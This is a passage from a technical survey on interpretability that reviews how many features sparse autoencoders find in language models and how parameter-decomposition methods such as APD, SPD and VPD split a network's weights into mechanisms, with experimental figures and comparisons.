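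So when data consist of separate features, an SAE can find them all. The test was easy, though, because 50 features fit into 100 dimensions without overlapping. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size (3,200) and L0 (20). BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two kinds of data. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which plants more than 16,000 features with correlations and hierarchies, one SAE design used the overlap between features to reconstruct activations better without learning the features.

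Even with planted features, there may be no single correct L0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that latents' directions match the truth best at one L0 and their activations at another. An average L0 can also be misleading. In an experiment described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), half the samples combined three features and half combined twenty, so the true L0 was 11.5, far from the number in any sample.

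### Estimating L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the features. Latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. They therefore averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. In the 50-feature experiment, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

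They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that use only a few latents each. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so on this evidence many of their latents are mixtures.

The figure of 200 is rough. For one Gemma layer, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of higher settings, and at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure for ruling out settings that are clearly too low, and think it less reliable for finding the best one. Even an exact L0 would give only the number of features present on a typical token, not the total number.

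### A theorem about atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the most ambitious recent case that a network has a true number of features. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, with non-negative strengths, and that the directions don't overlap too much. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. They prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K latents per input. A dictionary with fewer than M latents can be exact only if it sometimes uses at least 2K of them at once. If the assumptions hold, M is therefore a property of the network.

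The nine-latent dictionary describes each picture of a coloured shape with one latent where the six-latent dictionary needs two. The theorem appears to rule this out, but the pictures don't meet its assumptions. One latent is enough because every colour and shape always has the same strength. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, the activations for blue squares would spread over part of a plane, and no single direction could reproduce them all. The pictures also leave out many combinations, such as red with blue. Language does too, since one token can't refer to a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once, so the theorem's conditions are unlikely to hold exactly for a language model.

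The theorem assumes that atomic features exist, so Peng and colleagues derived predictions to test this. If the features exist, SAEs with suitable sparsity should recover the most common ones first and keep them as the dictionary grows. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They counted two latents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of directions for one model and 69.4 per cent for the other had a match in every larger SAE.

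They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gave an overlap of at most 15 per cent and usually almost none. The overlap between SAEs therefore probably reflects more than similarity between the texts.

Peng and colleagues also propose an explanation for feature splitting. In one model, the latent that best matched words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then more accurate in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs the same L0 as the largest. This fits the finding that a low L0 produces mixtures, and suggests that some splitting comes from the sparsity setting and would not occur at a better one.

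These results are good evidence that some directions belong to the model and don't depend on the size of the SAE, but they don't show how many such directions there are. About 3,000 of the 4,096 directions persisted in each model, which is at best a minimum for the total, and Peng and colleagues expect M to be very large. Both models produce embeddings of whole texts, so the results may not carry over to the layers of a model that predicts the next token.

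### Changing only the random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights, determined by a number called the seed. If an SAE finds the network's own features, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs with different seeds on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

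The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so the researchers had to pair them up before comparing them. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents for the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

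Adding more seeds reduced the disagreement slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of each SAE's latents, or roughly 11,500, matched nothing in the other eight. The nine dictionaries therefore contain more than 100,000 latents that appear only once, over three times the size of any one dictionary. Some of these are easy to interpret. For example, one latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the latent paired with it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A list of features from a single SAE can therefore omit many that another SAE would include.

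Agreement also depended on the training settings. It was higher with longer training, with smaller dictionaries, and with an L1 penalty rather than TopK. Leask and colleagues had found far more agreement between SAEs of the same size, but theirs were small and used the L1 penalty. Among TopK SAEs, agreement fell as the number of active latents rose. This fits poorly with the view that most SAEs have too low an L0, because on that view raising L0 should bring SAEs closer to the true features and so increase agreement between seeds.

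*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, about 75 per cent of the latents in one SAE had a match in another. The matching rule was more lenient than the one used for Pythia, since it compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a match. However, a one-to-one rule gave nearly identical results in this study. Most latents recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

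The latents that rarely recurred mattered less to the model. They were active on about 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable latents to compensate for their lower activity. Yet the unstable latents of one SAE, taken together, pointed into much the same region of activation space as those of another, so they weren't random. The individual directions within that region differed between SAEs.

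*Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement to the encoder and decoder being free to point in different directions. Training that aligns them made both ReLU and TopK SAEs agree more across seeds. However, greater agreement does not prove that the features are better. The same paper traces the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, another design, to starting every run from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose similarly learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope had used one seed, which could make them look more alike than independent SAEs would.

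A figure such as 42 per cent also depends on how researchers define a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports one figure for latents with any close match in the other dictionary and a stricter one that follows Paulo and Belrose. It also excludes latents whose own encoder and decoder directions have a similarity of 0.1 or less.

### Two clouds and a thousand latents

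Makelov and colleagues' two-cloud data give another reason why even perfectly trained SAEs may not reveal a true number of features. A large SAE had a lower loss on these data than one with a single latent per cloud, and the arithmetic of the example helps explain why.

The two clouds lay in 100 dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. The points varied around each centre with a variance of 1 in every dimension. More than 95 per cent of the points could be assigned to the right cloud, so the number two describes the data well. But the average squared length of a point is 2² + 100 = 104, of which only 4 comes from the cloud's centre and the other 100 from scatter. An SAE with two latents, one pointing at each centre, can't reconstruct most of the scatter, which leaves a lot of error that extra latents could reduce.

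Makelov and colleagues gave the large SAE 1,000 latents, with encoder directions drawn at random from a shrunken copy of the same data. The large SAE did better at every penalty they tested, up to the point where the two-latent SAE was almost never active. Large SAEs that they trained on the data also used many latents. The dictionary with the lowest loss has many more entries than the two clouds in the data, because lowering the loss requires reconstructing everything in the data accurately.

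SAEs can also find too few features. One attention head in GPT-2 Small represents two names from a sentence, the repeated name and the one the model should predict, and both affect its output. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 8,192 latents on this head. The SAEs often had a latent for each of the 216 possible names as the name to predict, but never for more than 22 of them as the repeated name. The vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter. When the researchers weakened the vectors for the names to predict, latents for more of the repeated names appeared.

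### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that gives less weight to rarely used latents, so that it doesn't need a threshold for including them. They add up each latent's strength over a large sample and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share, pᵢ. They then calculate the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and take its exponential:

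H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = exp(H)

One measure of superposition is the ratio ψ = F/N, where F is the number of effective features and N is the number of neurons. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that the layer carries more features than it could without interference.

Suppose a layer of two neurons has an SAE with four latents. If each latent has a quarter of the total strength, H is ln 4 and F is 4. If one latent dominates, F falls below 4, although the SAE still has four latents.

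| Shares of total strength | H | F | ψ with two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.940 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.426 | 4.16 | 2.08 |

In the third row, at least some of the four directions overlap, because four directions can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. Yet ψ is below 1, which should mean no superposition. F therefore measures how evenly a layer uses its latents, and it can be much lower than the number of features the layer represents.

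In the last row, the dominant latent from the second row is split into two equal halves. F rises from 2.56 to 4.16 although the network hasn't changed, so feature splitting in the SAE affects the measure. Bereska and colleagues tested how serious this is by training SAEs of many sizes on small networks that had learned simple logical tasks. With a strong enough L1 penalty, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty it kept rising, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter.

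The method worked well on toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, where F calculated from an SAE correlated at 0.94 with F calculated from the network's weights. For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active at least once in the sample. The main text gives 5,600 effective features, but a figure caption gives 10,000 for what appears to be the same layer.

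The measure assumes that features are directions, that they contribute independently, and that the SAE has found them. It also depends on the inputs sampled. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare networks under identical settings rather than as a literal count. In such comparisons, they found that dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half.

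### The strong feature hypothesis

People who hope for a complete count of features rely on what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, everything a network represents corresponds to directions in activation space, each direction stands for one thing a person could understand, and the network computes by operating on these features. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to use such a list to check safety properties, for example that a model will never lie.

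Considerable evidence, including the latents that recur across sizes and seeds, supports the weaker hypothesis that networks represent many things as directions. But finding many features that are directions doesn't show that all features are. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange some concepts, including ones related to time, in circles.

A circle has no obvious number of features. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with every time equally common. An SAE can't use negative strengths, so it needs at least three directions to reach the whole circle, with up to two active at once. With 24 directions, it could approximate each time with one latent. The circle could therefore be counted as one concept, two dimensions, three latents or 24 latents. Rotating the three directions together by any angle gives an equally good dictionary, so which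 one training finds would depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose suggest that features of this kind could explain some of the disagreement between their SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a similar argument by Bhalla and colleagues, who expect SAEs trained with different seeds to divide a concept with several dimensions in different ways.

Even where features are directions, they may not correspond to anything a person could recognise in the input. A computer program that repeats a step often keeps a count of the repetitions. The program needs this counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the data being processed. If a network had a latent like this, researchers who looked only at the texts that activate it might dismiss it as meaningless, because its function would be clear only from the rest of the computation.

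Some of a network's knowledge may not be represented as features. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can have knowledge tacitly, through the way it behaves, without storing it as a separate item. A chess program such as AlphaZero may choose one move over another because that move led to better positions on average across the many continuations it searched. The program stores the result of the search, but the reasons for the choice may not exist anywhere as a feature, in which case a complete list of its features would leave them out.

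## Counting mechanisms in the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights, rather than its activations as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does. The components must add up to the original weights, whereas an SAE's latents don't have to add up to any fixed total. Researchers who favour parameter decomposition argue that this constraint, together with a strict test of which components each input needs, stops the number of components from growing just because the method is allowed more of them.

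### Writing the weights as a sum

Listing all of a network's weights in order gives one very long vector, θ. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed writing θ as a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The components must add up to the original weights, a requirement called faithfulness. Countless sets of components meet it, so the method adds two more requirements. Any one input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning it spans few layers and has a low rank. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output.) Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single component that every input needs.

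Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread across many neurons and several layers. One component could contain exactly those weights. Setting that component to zero should change only the outputs that depend on the fact.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps the components with the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce the original network's output by themselves. They tried it on the small network that compresses five features into two numbers. Its weight matrix has five columns, one per feature, so they expected five components with one column each. APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11 per cent too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix,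 could find at most two components here because the matrix has rank two.

A second network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron took part in several of them. APD found a component for each function. It started with 130 components because some stop being used during training.

APD was hard to scale. Every component was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to choose in advance how many components to keep active. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix W into subcomponents of rank one:

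W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activation with a vector v, scales a vector u by the result, and adds it to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows for superposition. Subcomponents that work together can later be grouped into a larger component. The new method, SPD, also no longer fixes the number of active subcomponents. It learns which ones each input needs by removing the others at random.

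In the network with 100 functions, APD divided the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output into 100 components. SPD later divided it into 50 subcomponents, many of which were active even when only one function was in use. Bushnaq and colleagues treat these subcomponents as a single component of rank 50, and they attribute APD's result to a badly chosen number of active components. The count for this matrix is therefore 100, 50 or one, depending on the method and on whether the unit is the subcomponent or the component.

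A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, uses a sparse dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input. If the layer is linear, meaning that it only multiplies by a matrix, a transcoder can keep adding narrower latents without limit. The researchers also tested whether SPD splits components this way, by inserting a matrix that leaves its input unchanged into the middle of the five-feature network. SPD had room for 20 subcomponents in each matrix. It used five for the features and two for the inserted matrix, which has rank two, and the rest shrank to almost nothing.

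### How VPD tests which pieces an input needs

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds on SPD to introduce adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the first method to handle a whole language model. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a remainder, Δ, that training keeps small.

At every token, each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output; if g is 1, the subcomponent must stay. A separate transformer, trained alongside the subcomponents, predicts these values from the original model's activations. Each value is therefore a prediction about the effect of ablating a subcomponent, and VPD trains the transformer by carrying out ablations.

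To do this, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, so the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask equals r, and the subcomponent can be fully present, absent or anything in between. If g is 0.3, at least 30 per cent of it remains. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0, so it must be removable too.

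VPD runs the model with the masked weights and uses KL divergence to measure how much its predictions differ from the original model's. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. Ideally the predictions would hardly change for any choice of r, but there are infinitely many choices, so VPD can test only some of them. The stochastic test draws r at random, as SPD did. The adversarial test uses an optimizer, called the adversary, to search for the values of r that damage the predictions most.

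Random masks alone were not enough for language models. They measure the decomposition's average performance, but a few combinations of ablations can degrade it far more than a typical one. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, an adversarial search could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

### Why removal must work in any combination

A more lenient test would remove all the unneeded pieces at once and check that the output stays the same, but this can miss pieces that matter. Suppose one piece raises the probability of a word and another lowers it by the same amount. The prediction stays the same if both are removed but changes if only one is. VPD counts both as important.

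The lenient test would also accept a decomposition unrelated to how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a separate component for every data point. Each component, used alone, gives exactly the network's output on its own data point, and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more component, with an importance of 0 on every input, makes the components sum to the original weights.

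This decomposition is a lookup table. It reconstructs every training output perfectly, needs only one component per input, and its components add up to the network's weights. But anyone could build it without looking inside the network, and it would not work on new data. It would have one more component than there are data points.

The lookup table fails once the output has to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant components is removed. On a given input, all the components made for other inputs have an importance of 0, so it should not matter whether they are present. But leaving some of them in would interfere with the right component and change the output.

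The same rule discourages feature splitting. Suppose a matrix passes points in a plane through unchanged. Two subcomponents are enough, one for each coordinate, and most points need both. A decomposition could lower the total importance by using twelve subcomponents spaced 15 degrees apart and marking only the one closest to the input as needed. The output would be nearly right with the other eleven removed, but six times the correct size with all twelve present. The remainder Δ could cancel the excess, but Δ must be removable too. A penalty on the number of active pieces would favour the twelve, as it favoured the nine latents for coloured shapes, but the ablation test rules them out.

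Another reason for the rule is that researchers can usually explain only one prediction at a time and want to combine those explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. That works only if the components added for one input don't interfere with the output on the other.

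However, even a good decomposition wouldn't be robust to an unrestricted adversary. In a network with superposition, unused mechanisms each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. The adversary could change the output by keeping every mechanism whose noise pushes it one way and removing those that push it the other way. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate decompositions with an adversary that must use the same values of r for all the texts in a batch, so that it has to find faults that recur. They say they don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

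### The five losses

VPD's training objective adds together five losses. Their weights are not directly comparable because the losses measure different quantities.

| Loss | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions under the most damaging masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changed predictions under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | High causal importances | 0.0002 |
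| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that many tokens need | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The size of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The importance minimality loss raises each subcomponent's importance to a power p and adds up the results. The value of p starts at 2, which makes training easier, and gradually falls to 0.4, which brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. Splitting one needed subcomponent into two identical halves would increase the loss, because the model would need both halves.

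Frequency minimality addresses a different problem, which is that one rank-one subcomponent can contain two unrelated mechanisms. Suppose a subcomponent is needed on 100 tokens in a batch, 50 for one mechanism and 50 for the other. Splitting it in two leaves the total importance at 100, so importance minimality does not favor the split. The frequency loss for a subcomponent needed s times in a batch is s·log₂(1 + s). This is about 666 for the single subcomponent and 567 in total for the two, so the frequency loss favors splitting it.

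In one theoretical construction, layers only 21 neurons wide hold 64 rank-one mechanisms, only one of which is in use at a time. The mechanisms form eight groups of eight, and the sum of each group is still a rank-one matrix. These eight sums would satisfy importance minimality, so that criterion alone could give a count of eight instead of 64.

The number of subcomponents therefore depends partly on how heavily each loss is weighted. Bushnaq and colleagues report that weighting the frequency loss too lightly tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several functions. They describe the weight on the importance loss as one of the most sensitive settings. In the earlier SPD experiments, setting it too high split the rank-50 output matrix into about 100 pieces. They later traced most of that splitting to an implementation detail that let masks become negative.

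They acknowledge that the objective is provisional. They want a short description of the network's computation, but the losses shorten a description of the weights that each input needs, which is only a proxy. They also know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back.

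| Layer | Subcomponents available | Alive | Needed per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

In this table, a subcomponent is alive if its average causal importance is above one in a million, and needed at a position if its importance there is above zero. About 2 per cent of the live subcomponents are needed at a typical position. For comparison, singular value decomposition would give up to 768 pieces for each matrix, or 18,432 in total, and a typical activation would involve nearly all of them to some degree.

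Many of the subcomponents have recognizable roles. One in the second layer's attention responds to the word "it", another to newlines and the ends of texts, and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Most have weights spread over several attention heads, so counting heads would miss them. For example, two subcomponents with weights in many heads work together to direct attention to recent tokens, and ablating one of them greatly reduced that attention.

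Those two are unusual in being active on more than 96 per cent of tokens, and they point to a weakness in VPD, which separates mechanisms by finding inputs that need one and not another. A commenter on *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, an announcement of VPD, expects it to have trouble with a layer in which many circuits are all in use on every token. It would have the same trouble with circuits that are always used together. There could be many such mechanisms, and their number would have little effect on which subcomponents VPD finds.

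### The count when capacity grows

To test for splitting in the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, from about 19,500 to 155,600. The number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and accuracy and sparsity hardly changed. By contrast, when transcoder dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, nearly all the added latents came into use.

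The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 and the 9,972 live subcomponents in the main decomposition describe the same decomposition, since an appendix identifies the standard-size run in this experiment as the main run. The figures differ because they use different tests for whether a subcomponent is alive. The 9,972 figure uses average importance, as in the table above, while the 6,500 to 7,000 figure includes subcomponents that activate at least once per million tokens.

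Taken literally, the two definitions should give the opposite result. An importance can't exceed 1, so a subcomponent with an average above one in a million must have a nonzero importance more than once per million tokens. Every subcomponent that passes the first test should therefore pass the second. The capacity experiment may have ignored very small importances or left out some matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues say elsewhere that many tiny importances are not meaningful, which makes a cut-off hard to choose. They prefer to rank subcomponents by average importance, because they typically see a sharp gap between live and dead subcomponents.

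Whichever threshold is right, the flat line is strong evidence that spare capacity does not inflate VPD's count, at least for this model. Even the smallest run had room for nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used. The researchers saw the same pattern in toy models and in a smaller language model trained on simple stories. In SAEs, by contrast, the number of live latents kept increasing as the dictionaries grew.

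Runs can find a similar number of subcomponents without finding the same ones. The researchers also compared the directions that MLP subcomponents write to, counting two as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the half-size run had more than one match in the four-times run, compared with 57 per cent of the latents in a 4,000-latent transcoder when matched against the 32,000-latent version. The researchers take this as further evidence that VPD doesn't split features. However, the similarity between VPD runs was low in general, so the low rate of multiple matches may partly reflect subcomponents that had no match at all.

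### The same count with different pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the pieces themselves vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. For each piece in one run, they found the most similar piece in another run, then averaged the similarity scores.

| Pieces compared across seeds | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written (u) | 0.48 |
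| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |

Whole subcomponents score lower than their directions because two subcomponents match well only if their read and write directions are both similar. Before training, the average best match was about 0.13 for directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents, so the trained runs do have something in common. But transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, agree far more from run to run. In these tests, VPD gave a stable number of pieces, while the number from transcoders depended on the dictionary. The transcoders' pieces were fairly reproducible,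 though, whereas VPD's varied from run to run.

Some of this variation may be harmless. If a mechanism has a rank of 50, any 50 rank-one pieces with the right sum will represent it, and runs with different seeds can produce different pieces. Grouping subcomponents into components should then remove much of the disagreement, but it raised the average only from 0.28 to 0.32. The method groups subcomponents by minimizing description length, and the researchers had not tuned it carefully, so better grouping might help more.

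Bushnaq and colleagues also consider the explanation that there may be no single correct set of mechanisms. Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour, and there may likewise be many equally good ways to decompose one network. They would like more agreement between seeds, but care more about whether each decomposition reflects the network's computation.

### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

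The count of 205 subcomponents per position means little unless those subcomponents account for most of the model's performance. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. They also found the point in training at which the original model had performed as well as these subcomponents do.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
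|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A model that uses only the 205 or so needed subcomponents at each position is about as good as the original was after 12 per cent of its training. This figure looks worse than the rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 because language models improve quickly at first and slowly later, but it still means that the list leaves out much of what the model learned late in training. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the equivalent figure was only 10 per cent when an SAE with 16 million latents replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though they warn that such comparisons between models are rough.

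Random masks give a better result than keeping only the needed subcomponents because they leave the others partly in place. So the subcomponents with an importance of 0 contribute something, even though VPD treats them as unneeded.

The adversary finds larger faults if it searches for longer. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of optimization, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore wrecks the model, so the rule that excludes lookup tables holds only approximately. Some of the failure may come from the adversary exploiting harmless noise, but Bushnaq and colleagues think that much greater robustness is possible. A decomposition that robust might need more than 205 subcomponents per position, because it would have to mark some of the damaging ones as needed.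 The number needed for a single prediction, such as closing a bracket, also depends on which masks the researchers use.

### Comparing active parts across methods

VPD appears to give a shorter account of the model than transcoders do, but the two methods count different things. Each latent in a per-layer transcoder writes to one MLP's output, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. Each VPD subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, and each MLP has two. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the methods under three definitions of sparsity.

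The simplest count is the number of active parts in each module, meaning active latents for a transcoder and active subcomponents per weight matrix for VPD. The next is the number of active parts used to rebuild one MLP's output, which adjusts for latents that write to several layers and for VPD's two matrices per MLP. The last is the total number of parameters in the active parts, which accounts for differences in their size.

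They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. At a given sparsity, VPD did better than both kinds of transcoder under all three definitions. But this test of the model's final output favored VPD, because they had trained VPD to preserve that output and the transcoders only to rebuild each layer's activations.

VPD's lead disappeared when researchers also trained the transcoders on the final output. The best transcoders did better than VPD when tested the way they had been trained. For example, per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by about 0.23 when each received the original model's activations, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

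In the original test, each of these transcoders received clean activations, unaffected by errors in earlier layers. They did badly when each one received the output of the transcoders before it, errors included, and the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with the errors present did badly on clean activations. VPD's loss increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 in both conditions, and also when the researchers replaced one MLP at a time.

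Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to correct for one another's mistakes, which the original MLPs don't do. A transcoder can therefore match the model's output with few active parts but compute it differently. The low count is then partly due to the transcoder itself, and comparing sparsity alone would not reveal this.

### Decomposing a model for selected inputs

The number of live subcomponents also depends on the text that researchers use. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) use this dependence deliberately in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They search only for subcomponents needed on chosen inputs and leave everything else in an undivided remainder, which must be removable on those inputs and stays in place on all others.

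The first test used the network that computes 100 functions. For three chosen inputs, the method recovered exactly three mechanisms in the matrix leading into the neurons. The next test used the four-layer language model and CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 for the full decomposition, and used about 7 per cent as much computation. A model made of only these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on other computer languages and on English.

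The 1,638 targeted subcomponents are not simply a subset of the 9,972 in the full decomposition. They handle only the activations that CSS text produces, so a mechanism that the full decomposition describes as one piece could look different here. Adding up the counts for separate kinds of text would not give the total either, because many subcomponents active on CSS are also active on other text.

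Runs agree better on very narrow targets. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same model for just two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which it completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds produced closely matching subcomponents, especially in the directions they read. One run produced 77 subcomponents. When the researchers decomposed the model for each line separately, 69 of the 77 strongly matched subcomponents from those decompositions: 18 for numpy only, 19 for pandas only, and 32 that both lines seemed to use. For narrow tasks, both the number of subcomponents and the subcomponents themselves seem fairly stable.

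The same two lines needed 248 subcomponents in a larger model with twelve layers. To test whether these were real parts of the computation, the researchers swapped the directions written by two pairs of them. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its other predictions hardly changed. VPD does not train for this kind of edit, so the edit's success is good evidence that the edited subcomponents store the associations.

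Redundant mechanisms could make any of these counts too low. If two mechanisms do the same job, keeping either one preserves the output, and the penalty on importance favours keeping only one, so the other may be counted as unneeded. Vigouroux and Sharkey think this problem could be worse in their method because the redundant mechanism may end up in the remainder. They note that full decompositions have not solved it either.

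### Larger models

No one has yet published a full VPD decomposition of a large language model, and an independent test on single matrices gave poor results. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For Gemma's VPD components, it was right 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. VPD's components also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

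The researchers compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, which scored 62 per cent on the same test with an overlap of 0.03. VPD is sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap. VPD evaluates a component by its effect on the model's final output, which may be many layers away, and the researchers suggest that this distance is the main difficulty. Adding a loss at the output of the matrix itself improved VPD's results, though they remained worse than ASPD's.

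Cao and colleagues also question whether weights can determine their own decomposition, because a matrix can be decomposed in many ways and the weights alone don't show which of these the model's activations use. ASPD therefore learns a sparse dictionary for the activations while it decomposes the matrix, and pairs each latent with one rank-one piece of the matrix that is present only when the latent is active. They describe a transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition in which the same direction both detects a feature and reads from the activation.

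This makes the components easier to interpret, but the researcher again has to choose how many there are before training, because ASPD has exactly as many components as latents. For Gemma, Cao and colleagues chose 36,864 components and an average of 32 active per token.

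## How many circuits explain one behaviour

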